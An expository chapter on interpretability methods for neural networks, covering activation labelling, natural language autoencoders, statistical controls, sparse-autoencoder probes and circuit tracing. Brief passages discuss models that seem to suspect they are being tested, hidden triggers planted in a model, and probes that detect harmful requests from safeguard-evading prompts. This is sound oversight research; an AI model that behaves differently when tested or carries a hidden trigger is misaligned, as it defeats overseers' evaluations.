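Real examples can mislead too. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activate single neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. The top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs when drawn from Quora questions, events on specific dates when drawn from Wikipedia, and people taking things out of pockets and briefcases when drawn from novels. Most readers who saw only one of these lists would have thought they understood the neuron.

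Neuron 221 was not unusual. Across four collections of text, the neurons they checked had 2.5 different patterns each on average. Two people judged independently whether sets of ten sentences had anything in common:

| Where the ten sentences came from | Both judges found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| Random sentences | 14% |

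The row for random directions is the most troubling, because there is no reason to think a random direction represents anything in the network.

The explanation is largely geometric. Each collection of text forms a separate cloud of points in BERT's activation space. Moving as far as possible in a given direction leads to a different spot on the edge of each cloud. Nearby sentences tend to be similar, so the ten sentences at any such spot will have something in common, whatever the direction.

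A biologist who took top examples only from human proteins could make the same mistake, and should repeat the search on bacteria, viruses and artificial sequences. Comparing the activations also helps. For most pairs of collections, the top ten activations did not overlap in range, so the top sentences in one collection activated the neuron less than those in the other. The illusion is probably weaker for the latents of a sparse autoencoder, because a latent that is never active in a collection has no top sentences there, whereas a direction has ten in every collection.

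### Labels written and scored by AI

Testing units on people is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or $3.60 per unit. At that price, testing the dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet would cost about $120 million. Colin and colleagues spent less per feature, 22 cents, by paying about 440 people $2.95 each, or $1,300 in total, to cover some 6,000 features. However, most features got only one or two clicks, which is enough to compare networks but not to judge a particular feature.

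Researchers therefore let language models write the labels and check them. The standard procedure dates from 2023. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe it and adapt it to images:

1. Take the ten inputs on which the latent is most active, and rescale its activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Give five of these inputs, with the activations marked, to a language model called the explainer, which writes a short description of what they have in common.
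3. Give the description to a second model, the simulator, together with the other five top inputs and five random ones. The simulator sees no activations and has to predict them, piece by piece.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the description was no help.

In text, the pieces are tokens. For images, Chiaburu and colleagues cut each picture into a grid and have another model caption every square, so the explainer never receives the picture itself, and the result depends on how fine the grid is. They also compared the scores with measures of a dictionary's quality that take less computation, such as how accurately it reconstructs activations and how few latents it uses. These measures correlated neither with the scores nor with one another, so a dictionary that does well on them may still be hard to label.

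Using the strongest inputs makes the test easy, as it did in the first human experiments. Suppose latent 4,071 responds to any two cysteines a few positions apart, but most strongly when two histidines follow, as in a zinc finger. The explainer is given only the top examples, so it writes "zinc finger". The simulator then predicts 10 for every zinc finger and 0 for everything else.

| Proteins in the test | True activations | Predictions | Correlation |
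|---|---|---|---|
| Five strongest and five random | 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.99 |
| Ten weakly active, two of them zinc fingers | 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the second test, the zinc fingers and the other proteins both have an average activation of 2, so the label is useless there. Weak activations can also make up most of a latent's total activation. If the latent is strongly active at 500 positions, with an average of 9, and weakly active at 9,500, with an average of 2, the strong activations make up only 19% of the total.

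How much this matters depends on what the label is for. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when they are strongly active. If that also holds for latents, the label "zinc finger" would be good enough to predict much of what the model does. But it would mislead a biologist who wanted to know what the model had learned, which in this example is a more general fact about pairs of cysteines.

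A label can also be too broad and still score well. Many zinc fingers bind DNA, and most proteins do not, so "protein that binds DNA" would score about as well as "zinc finger" in a test against five random proteins. Testing the label on DNA-binding proteins without zinc fingers would show the difference, but whoever designs the test has to think of including them.

### Putting a whole activation vector into words

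Even when each latent has a label, a reader must still combine about 300 labels for every token. Newer tools use a language model to describe the whole activation vector directly, without a dictionary of latents.

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes a vector as part of its input and answers questions about it, such as what language the text is in. Researchers train it on vectors for which they already know the answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports two problems with oracles that Anthropic researchers trained. Rewording a question could move the scores by ten percentage points in either direction. The oracles also made up confident answers, which a question can suggest. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is a plausible answer even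 for an oracle that has learned nothing from the vector.

The natural language autoencoder, introduced in the same paper, works without questions. It is like a sparse autoencoder, but with a few paragraphs of English in place of the list of latents. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, turns the vector into text. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to reconstruct the original vector. Both are first trained on summaries written by another AI model. They are then trained together, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward for closer reconstructions. In the finished versions, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

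Reading the descriptions has already led to discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. So the researchers looked for training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer, and they found some.

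The descriptions also contain many errors, which researchers measure in three ways. The simplest is the reconstruction error. In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. However, a description that copies the input can also do this. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that saw only the last twelve tokens of the original text and no description. It explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for a full autoencoder that read the activations at twelve positions. The autoencoder's two parts could also develop a private code, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

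Another way is to check claims about the text against the text itself. Many are false, and further training did not make false claims rarer. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general topic rather than names or quotations, and when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims. One of their texts announced an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbaliser placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. A verbaliser rewarded for truth throughout training described an academic event, probably at a university, which is correct but much less informative. Adding the reward only at the end of training improved accuracy with little loss of detail.

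Claims about what the model is thinking are the hardest to check, because nobody knows the right answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied descriptions suggesting that the model suspected it was being tested. These descriptions were more common in real tests than in ordinary use, and usually became rarer when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that a vector registering only artificial wording or a benchmark's format would behave the same way. This objection seems right. The experiments show that the descriptions respond to something related to testing, but not that "the model believes this is a test" is the correct label for it.

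Training for better reconstruction can even make the descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions became worse at revealing how a model solved a maths problem, or when a text's author had lived, while the reconstructions were still improving. In their most encouraging result, the small model Qwen3-8B nearly always guessed facts about a text's author, such as their native language, better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, so the descriptions contained knowledge that the model had but could not report when asked.

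The biologist cannot use this method unchanged. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study, which works because that model can already write English. A protein language model can output only amino acid sequences, so the biologist would have to train a separate language model to read the protein model's activations.

### When an AI does the reading

AI labelling solves the time problem for dictionaries, but it can make it worse for whole vectors. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens, about the longest that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider practical, produces 5 million tokens of description. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about half an hour to read the conversation and 250 hours to read the descriptions. In practice another AI model has to search or summarise them, and the person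 reads the summary.

Whether automated labelling still counts as a survey depends on whether the person can vouch for the result. Tymoczko's argument about the four-colour theorem applies here with more force, because anyone who accepts the labels must assume that the labeller is reliable, and the labeller is itself a trained network that nobody has surveyed. Appel and Haken could at least say what their program was doing at each step.

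The premise can still have good evidence behind it, because people can check a labeller's work without understanding how the labeller works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, used an AI grader to decide which descriptions mentioned a test. Two of them also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader in 97% of cases. For a dictionary, people could do the simulator's job on a random sample of latents, reading the labels and predicting the activations. This would also catch labels that mean one thing to the AI models and another to people, which a score computed by two similar models might miss. Testing 400 latents would cost about $1,400 at Zimmermann's price of $3.60 per unit, and would estimate the share of labels in the whole dictionary that work for human readers to within about five percentage points.

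That would justify trusting a typical label, but not any particular one. Summaries also make rare errors and rare discoveries equally hard to find. If an AI model condenses 34 million labels into ten pages, it is unlikely to mention a single latent for an unknown protein structure.

Such a latent might not have a useful label. An explainer writes in existing words, so it would probably describe an unknown structure as the most similar known one, perhaps a "cysteine-rich region". That label would get a low score, but so would a bad label for a familiar feature, or any label for a latent that responds to nothing in particular. A biologist looking for discoveries should therefore examine the low-scoring latents instead of discarding them, starting with those that are active at the same place in many related proteins.

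In his talk, Olah describes neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. No everyday word existed for this feature, so researchers called the neurons high-low frequency detectors. They could do so because the feature has a short description in familiar terms. Some features may have no short description in any terms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information in a network is "unverbalizable". Their example is a hidden trigger planted in a model, which the model may be unable to describe even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

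Even then, a person might learn to recognise the feature without naming it, as people do with faces. The clicking test of Colin and colleagues measures this kind of recognition, because participants show where a feature is without having to say what it is. Across the six networks they tested, people could mostly describe the features of the same networks whose features they could locate. Six networks are too few to settle the matter, and an average over a whole network could easily hide individual features that people can locate but not name.

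## Testing whether the features are real

A label can fit a latent well even if the latent is nothing the network learned. The random directions in BERT already suggested this, since their top sentences seemed to have as much in common as those of real neurons. Before building on a finding such as "latent 4,071 represents zinc fingers", the biologist should run four checks, each of which catches a different mistake:

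1. *Repeat the analysis on an untrained network.* This catches features that come from the data or the method instead of from training.
2. *Train the dictionary again from a different random start.* This catches latents that only one training run happened to produce.
3. *Correct for the number of comparisons.* This catches matches that arise by chance when someone compares thousands of latents with hundreds of annotations.
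4. *Try a simpler method.* This catches results that nobody needed a dictionary to get.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

An untrained network has random weights, so any features a method finds in it cannot come from learning. Such a network can serve as a null model, a control in which a real finding should not appear.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained dictionaries on several open language models from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. They sampled 100 latents from each dictionary and had a language model label them. To score each label, they showed the model passages with some tokens marked and asked it whether the latent was active on those tokens. For the largest model, the scores from the trained network and the random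 ones overlapped. Measures of reconstruction were often similar too. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

In another control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word repeated. Scores fell almost to chance, which shows that not everything passes the test. A random network scores higher because it still receives the same vector each time a word appears, which preserves some information about the text.

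Heap and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that text already consists of sparse features, which random layers preserve. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z lists a few active features and the columns of D are their directions. A layer that multiplies by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

One explanation is that a random network preserves the features in its input and changes only their directions, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. The other is that random networks create or sharpen sparse structure themselves. Passing word vectors, or even structureless random vectors, through a small random network made them easier to describe with few latents. These small experiments gave some support to both explanations but did not settle which matters more.

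The latents did differ in a way the scores did not capture. In random networks they tended to respond to one token or a few, while in trained networks they responded to a wider range, which grew in later layers. Because of this difference, Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not evidence of learning, and not that dictionaries for trained networks are meaningless. They also mention earlier work on chess, where dictionaries did considerably better on trained networks than on random ones. A concept such as a knight fork depends on the positions of several pieces, so a random network may not preserve it the way it preserves a single word.

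A protein model probably has features of both kinds. Even with random weights, it would receive the same vector for every cysteine, so its dictionary could easily contain a cysteine latent. A zinc-finger latent has to combine letters at four positions, which is much less likely without training. The biologist should therefore check whether this particular latent has a counterpart in the untrained model, rather than compare average scores. InterPLM, a study of features in a protein language model, included a randomised model as a control.

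Another test randomises part of the dictionary instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave each latent a random direction and let training move it only slightly, so that its overlap with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, the restricted dictionaries scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. The restriction is looser than it sounds, because a direction with an overlap of 0.8 with its starting point can still have an overlap of 0.6 with a direction unrelated to that starting point. But most researchers would consider 0.6 too low to call two latents the same, and the usual scores barely differed between the two kinds of dictionary.

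Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs all explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, the top-k design, recovered 43%. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the latents match the true features, especially the rare ones.

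### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for how many it tested, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, and proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. An estimate comes with a margin of error and has to do better than an explicit alternative. If B random networks go through the same analysis as the real one, the probability of doing as well by luck is

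p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, three of which match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The paper applies this test to probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations using labelled examples. Probes on every layer of BERT told positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. The words of a review reveal a lot about its tone, and some of that information remains after the text passes through random layers.

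A probe for geography passed the test, but by a modest margin. Using Pythia's input vectors for place names, before any layer had processed them, the probe explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while trained layers raised it slightly. Only the difference between those two results reflects what the later layers learned.

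The choice of control also depends on the question. Randomising every weight tests whether the network learned anything relevant, while keeping the trained input vectors and randomising the layers tests whether the layers add anything. Either test takes little compute for a probe, but a dictionary requires training a new sparse autoencoder on each random network. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

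Comparing against more random networks would not help if several explanations fit the real network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. Training two sparse autoencoders on the same network is enough to produce such competing explanations.

### Training the dictionary again

A sparse autoencoder's weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed. If a dictionary simply listed what the network had learned, a new seed might change the order of the latents, but not the latents themselves.

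Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximize total similarity, and counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for a small Pythia model shared 42% of their latents, and two dictionaries of 131,072 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the others.

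The shared latents are very unlikely to be coincidences, because the chance that two random directions in 768 dimensions overlap by 0.7 is below 10⁻⁸⁰. But a latent that appears in only one dictionary may still be meaningful. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other dictionary had an overlap of only 0.10, so that dictionary had apparently missed the feature. Anyone who reads a single dictionary will therefore miss interpretable features that another run would have found.

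In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were close to this average. Most reappeared nearly every time, and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to punctuation or word fragments. Switching off stable latents damaged the model's predictions much more than switching off four times as many unstable ones.

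In GPT-2, the latents that don't reappear are mostly minor ones. That is reassuring if the biologist wants the main features of a protein model, but less so if they are looking for something rare, because a latent for a rare structure could easily be unstable.

The share of stable latents also depends on the training settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of latents were stable when 64 could be active at once, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. Paulo and Belrose likewise found that agreement fell with more active latents or a larger dictionary, and rose with longer training. But the biologist may not have to train many dictionaries to find the stable latents. Given one stable and one unstable latent, statistics from a single run, including how crowded a latent's surroundings are, could identify the stable one 87% of the time.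 How often the latents were active, used alone, identified it only 61% of the time.

Several groups have tried to make dictionaries more repeatable. One proposal, the archetypal autoencoder, builds every direction from a fixed set of typical activations, and its inventors reported much better agreement between runs. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that the runs agreed because they all started from the same dictionary. With different random starts, archetypal dictionaries ended up about twice as far apart as ordinary ones. Agreement between runs is informative only if the runs could have disagreed.

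Brzozowski and Chung's remedy is to tie each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction so that their dot product is always 1. *Aligned Training* reports that this made separate runs on Gemma 2 2B agree more closely throughout training. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) changed both the design and the training procedure, and report better agreement and lower reconstruction error.

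Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. After some further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one. This method seems the safest choice for someone who wants reliable labels, though it takes more compute and leaves out rare features that appear in only a few runs.

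A broader finding sometimes repeats even when the latents do not. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks that learn to solve physical equations. Latents from different dictionaries for the same network matched poorly, with an average overlap of about 0.35. But when researchers retrained the network itself, the paper's measure of how localised the network's causal effects are was stable. The biologist should describe a finding at the level that repeats, for example as a group of latents that together respond to metal-binding sites.

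Repeatability does not make the untrained control unnecessary. A cysteine latent would probably reappear with every seed, and in the untrained network too.

### 7,800 matches by chance

Suppose the biologist now compares all 16,384 latents with 476 annotations from a protein database, such as "zinc finger" or "binds DNA". That makes 7,798,784 comparisons. If the biologist accepts any match that would occur by chance only one time in a thousand, about 7,800 matches will pass even if no latent is related to any annotation, and the best hundred of them would look very convincing.

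The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of even one false match below 5%, each match needs a p-value below 0.05/7,798,784, or about 6.4 × 10⁻⁹. This works no matter how the comparisons depend on one another, but it rejects many real matches.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the share of false matches among those accepted:

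1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose the share q of false matches to tolerate, such as 5%.
3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and accept the first k matches.

To see the drawbacks of each method, suppose 2,000 of the pairs are real matches and each produces a signal averaging five times its random error.

| Rule | Cutoff for p | Real matches found | Chance matches accepted |
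|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.001 | 1,944 | 7,797 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 5% | about 0.00001 | 1,543 | 81 |
| Bonferroni, 5% risk | 0.0000000064 | 491 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, the biologist finds nearly all the real matches, but only one in five accepted matches is real. Bonferroni accepts almost no false matches but misses three-quarters of the real ones. If the laboratory can follow up twenty matches chosen at random, it should expect about four real ones from the uncorrected list and nineteen from the Benjamini–Hochberg list. Benjamini–Hochberg is the best of the three for someone looking for hypotheses, even though it misses about 400 real matches that are on the uncorrected list.

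Another option is to explore one set of proteins freely and confirm the best candidates on another. If the biologist takes only twenty matches to the second set, the Bonferroni cutoff is 0.0025, which is much easier to meet. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) likewise recommends that researchers who use dictionaries to generate many hypotheses at once also use statistical tests designed for many hypotheses.

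All of these corrections work only if the original p-values are right. A thousand related zinc-finger proteins inherited much of their sequence from a common ancestor, so they are not independent observations. Treating them as independent makes the p-values far too small, and no correction for the number of comparisons will fix that. The second set of proteins should therefore come from different families.

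A match can also be statistically significant without showing that the network learned anything. Cysteines often pair up to form disulfide bonds, so a latent that only responds to the letter for cysteine will match the annotation "disulfide bond" far better than chance. The untrained network would reveal this problem by producing the same match. But random networks can't replace the correction, since reaching a p-value of 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ would take about 156 million of them. It is more practical to correct the individual matches with standard statistics, then check whether dictionaries from, say, 20 untrained networks produce as many matches.

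### Dictionaries against ordinary probes

The cysteine latent fails another check. The dictionary adds nothing if a simpler method does the same job, and anyone can find cysteines by searching for the letter C.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the most thorough comparison of this kind. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or a headline made the front page. For each task, they trained ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and other probes on only the 16 or 128 latents whose activations differed most between the two classes. They expected the latents to help most when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a probe limited to meaningful features should be less affected by such flaws in the data.

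Picking the best method after seeing the test results would favour whichever side had more methods. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore imagined a practitioner who picks the best method for each task using separate validation data, and measured whether adding dictionaries to the available methods improved the final result. With plenty of data, the practitioner chose a dictionary for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. Dictionaries brought no meaningful average improvement with scarce or unbalanced data either. With mislabelled data, where validation is unreliable, the ordinary probes also did better in a direct comparison.

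Dictionary probes also performed worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.64 on French sentences because it was not active on the French phrase at all. Nobody could have noticed from English examples that its label, "mentions of living rooms", was wrong.

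An earlier report from Anthropic had found a small advantage for dictionaries. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar advantage when the dictionary could use every token in a text but the ordinary probe could use only the last one. Dictionaries then won on 19.6% of tasks, compared with 2.2% when both used the last token. Once the ordinary probe could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%. The team writes in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for dictionaries kept disappearing as the baselines improved.

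In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a task with practical importance, detecting users who want help with something harmful. They tested their detectors on new kinds of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect even on these prompts. A single latent could not fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the probes on the new prompts. Training the dictionaries further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

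One of the team's experiments helps explain why. Probes trained on the dictionary's reconstruction could use any direction, but they also did worse on new prompts than probes trained on the original activations. So the trouble came partly from information the dictionary had discarded, and not only from the restriction to a few latents. The team moved most of its effort to other research but kept dictionaries as one tool among several.

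A biologist with a few hundred labelled zinc fingers can probably detect new ones better with an ordinary probe on the protein model's activations than with latent 4,071. A text search for two cysteines and two histidines at the right distances is also worth trying, and it needs no neural network.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that these experiments test dictionaries on the wrong task. In each, the researcher already knows which concept to detect. Researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of, but they can look for one in a dictionary's long list of candidates.

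Their main example is a method for finding out what makes news headlines popular. Researchers train a dictionary on numerical representations of the headlines, pick the latents that best predict clicks and have a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or asking a language model for ideas, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

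Peng and colleagues also explain why an unreliable latent does less harm here than when it is used as a detector. Once a latent has suggested that protests attract readers, people or an AI model can mark every headline about protests and test the idea directly. This test doesn't rely on the latent, so it would not be affected if the latent had missed half of those headlines, whereas missing half would make a detector useless.

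The negative studies partly support this view. Smith and colleagues found dictionaries helpful for noticing accidental differences between their harmful and harmless prompts. Similarly, when Kantamneni and colleagues studied a collection of human and AI-written texts, a latent that was mostly active on punctuation led them to notice that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. They then found that an ordinary probe, run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, was also most active on punctuation, so the dictionary wasn't strictly necessary. However, a dictionary can separate several causes that a probe mixes into one direction.

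The reply is weaker for discovering new biology. Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean that the researcher doesn't know which concept answers the question. The concept can be as familiar as surprise or protest, and a reader can check a headline for it in seconds. A protein structure that no database lists is unknown in a stronger sense, because no existing label describes it. Checking it may take months in a laboratory, so a false lead wastes far more time.

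Discovery also makes some of the other checks more important. Someone who picks the best of thousands of latents is especially likely to pick one that matches by chance, and a single dictionary may not contain the latent that matters. The comparisons that Peng and colleagues describe also don't include a dictionary with random directions, which did almost as well as a trained one on Korznikov and colleagues' tests.

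A biologist could test the reply by withholding the database entries for, say, fifty known structures from a team and seeing whether the team can rediscover them using a protein model trained without annotations. The team would rank candidate groups of proteins using a trained dictionary, a dictionary for an untrained copy of the model, the model's own neurons and an ordinary clustering of the sequences. If the trained dictionary's first thousand candidates included clearly more of the fifty structures than those of the other methods, Peng and colleagues would be right about biology as well as headlines.

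## Following the connections between features

Suppose latent 4,071 passes every check, so the biologist is fairly confident that the protein model detects zinc fingers. That still doesn't explain how the model detects them. It may find two cysteines and two histidines at the right distances and combine them, or it may recognise the protein's family from other parts of the sequence and infer the zinc finger from that. The dictionary could contain the same latent in either case, and only its connections to other latents would differ.

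Researchers use the term "circuit" for a set of units and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) represent a network as a graph G = (V, E), with neurons V and weighted connections E, and define a circuit as a subgraph that performs some coherent computation. Any group of neurons forms a subgraph, so the hard part is showing that a particular one performs such a computation.

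### Switching units off and swapping their values

The simplest test is ablation. A researcher replaces a unit's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and sees how the output changes. The average is often safer because a unit may never be at zero in normal use, so setting it to zero could make the network fail only because the value is unusual.

Activation patching copies an activation from a model's run on one input into its run on another. In an example from *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025), a researcher saves one component's activation while a model completes a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is. The researcher then pastes in that activation while the model completes the same sentence about the Colosseum. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component helps determine the city. The biologist could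 do the same with two proteins that differ in a single histidine.

To test a whole circuit, Arora and colleagues use two scores. Both rely on some measure m of the behaviour, such as how strongly the network prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject:

faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing))

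Here "nothing" means that every unit under study is ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose the preference is 4 in the whole network and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.6 and the rest of the network gives 1, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.25. The circuit produces nearly all of the preference by itself, but the rest of the network can still produce a quarter of it without the circuit.

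### A circuit with nine connections

A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the models' weights to be zero. In one of these models, the circuit that picks the closing mark has 12 units and 9 connections.

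1. Two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later component, called an attention head, copies information from earlier positions to the current one. Each position has a key and a value, and the current position has a query. The head adds up the values, giving each position a weight proportional to e^(query × key). In this circuit the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value.
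3. If the result is positive, the model closes the string with a double mark, and if it is negative, with a single one.

Suppose the query is 1, and the key is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens. The opening mark gets a weight of e⁶/(e⁶ + 9), or 98%, so the head copies its value almost unchanged.

When the OpenAI team set everything outside the circuit to its average value, the model still did the task almost perfectly. Ablating only the circuit badly damaged the model's performance.

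Another of their circuits decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. This is a poor way to count because the average also depends on the number of tokens. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket among 10. The team therefore expected the model to leave out the second closing bracket in long nested lists, and it did. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake, a second closing bracket where only one was needed. Ordinary networks of similar ability had the same weakness. The successful prediction of new mistakes is the best evidence that the team had understood the circuit, because it is a much harder test than explaining familiar successes.

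### What sparse networks give up

Across 20 simple Python tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large fraction of the remaining weights can be understood individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains difficult. Even in these small models, the team spent about a day on each circuit it interpreted by hand.

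Limiting activations instead of weights may be more efficient. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, of which only eight can be active at a time. Given descriptions of the neurons, an AI model could tell which passages activated them 87% of the time. The figure was 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss, and guessing would give 50%. For a story in which hungry Jack goes looking for something to do, 11 neurons reproduced 95% of the probability the model gave to "eat". Fourteen of 15 other prompts reached that level with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12.

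The ordinary model reached the same loss with an eighth as many neurons. That difference seems modest, but the model can handle little beyond children's stories, so nobody knows how large the difference would be for a model of proteins.

A biologist usually wants to understand a model that already exists. Gao and colleagues made a start on this by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary, and most work on existing networks uses a different method.

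### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network, but not how a layer turns its inputs into its outputs. A transcoder is a sparse substitute for the layer itself. It takes the layer's input, activates a few latents from a long list and adds up their directions to approximate the layer's output.

Researchers can check whether this helps in the children's-story model, because its true units are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained both kinds of dictionary on one of its layers and looked for the closest match to each neuron's output vector. The average overlap was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder.

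Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to study two Anthropic models, a small one with 18 layers and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their largest dictionaries had 10 million and 30 million latents. Each latent reads from one layer but can write to all the later ones, which makes chains of latents shorter. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an *attribution graph* as follows:

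1. They build a substitute model, in which latents replace the neurons of every layer while the attention heads stay in place. For the small model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.
2. They measure how far each transcoder's output is from the real layer's output on this prompt, and add the difference back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention weights at the values they had in the original. The substitute now gives exactly the original output, but only for this prompt.
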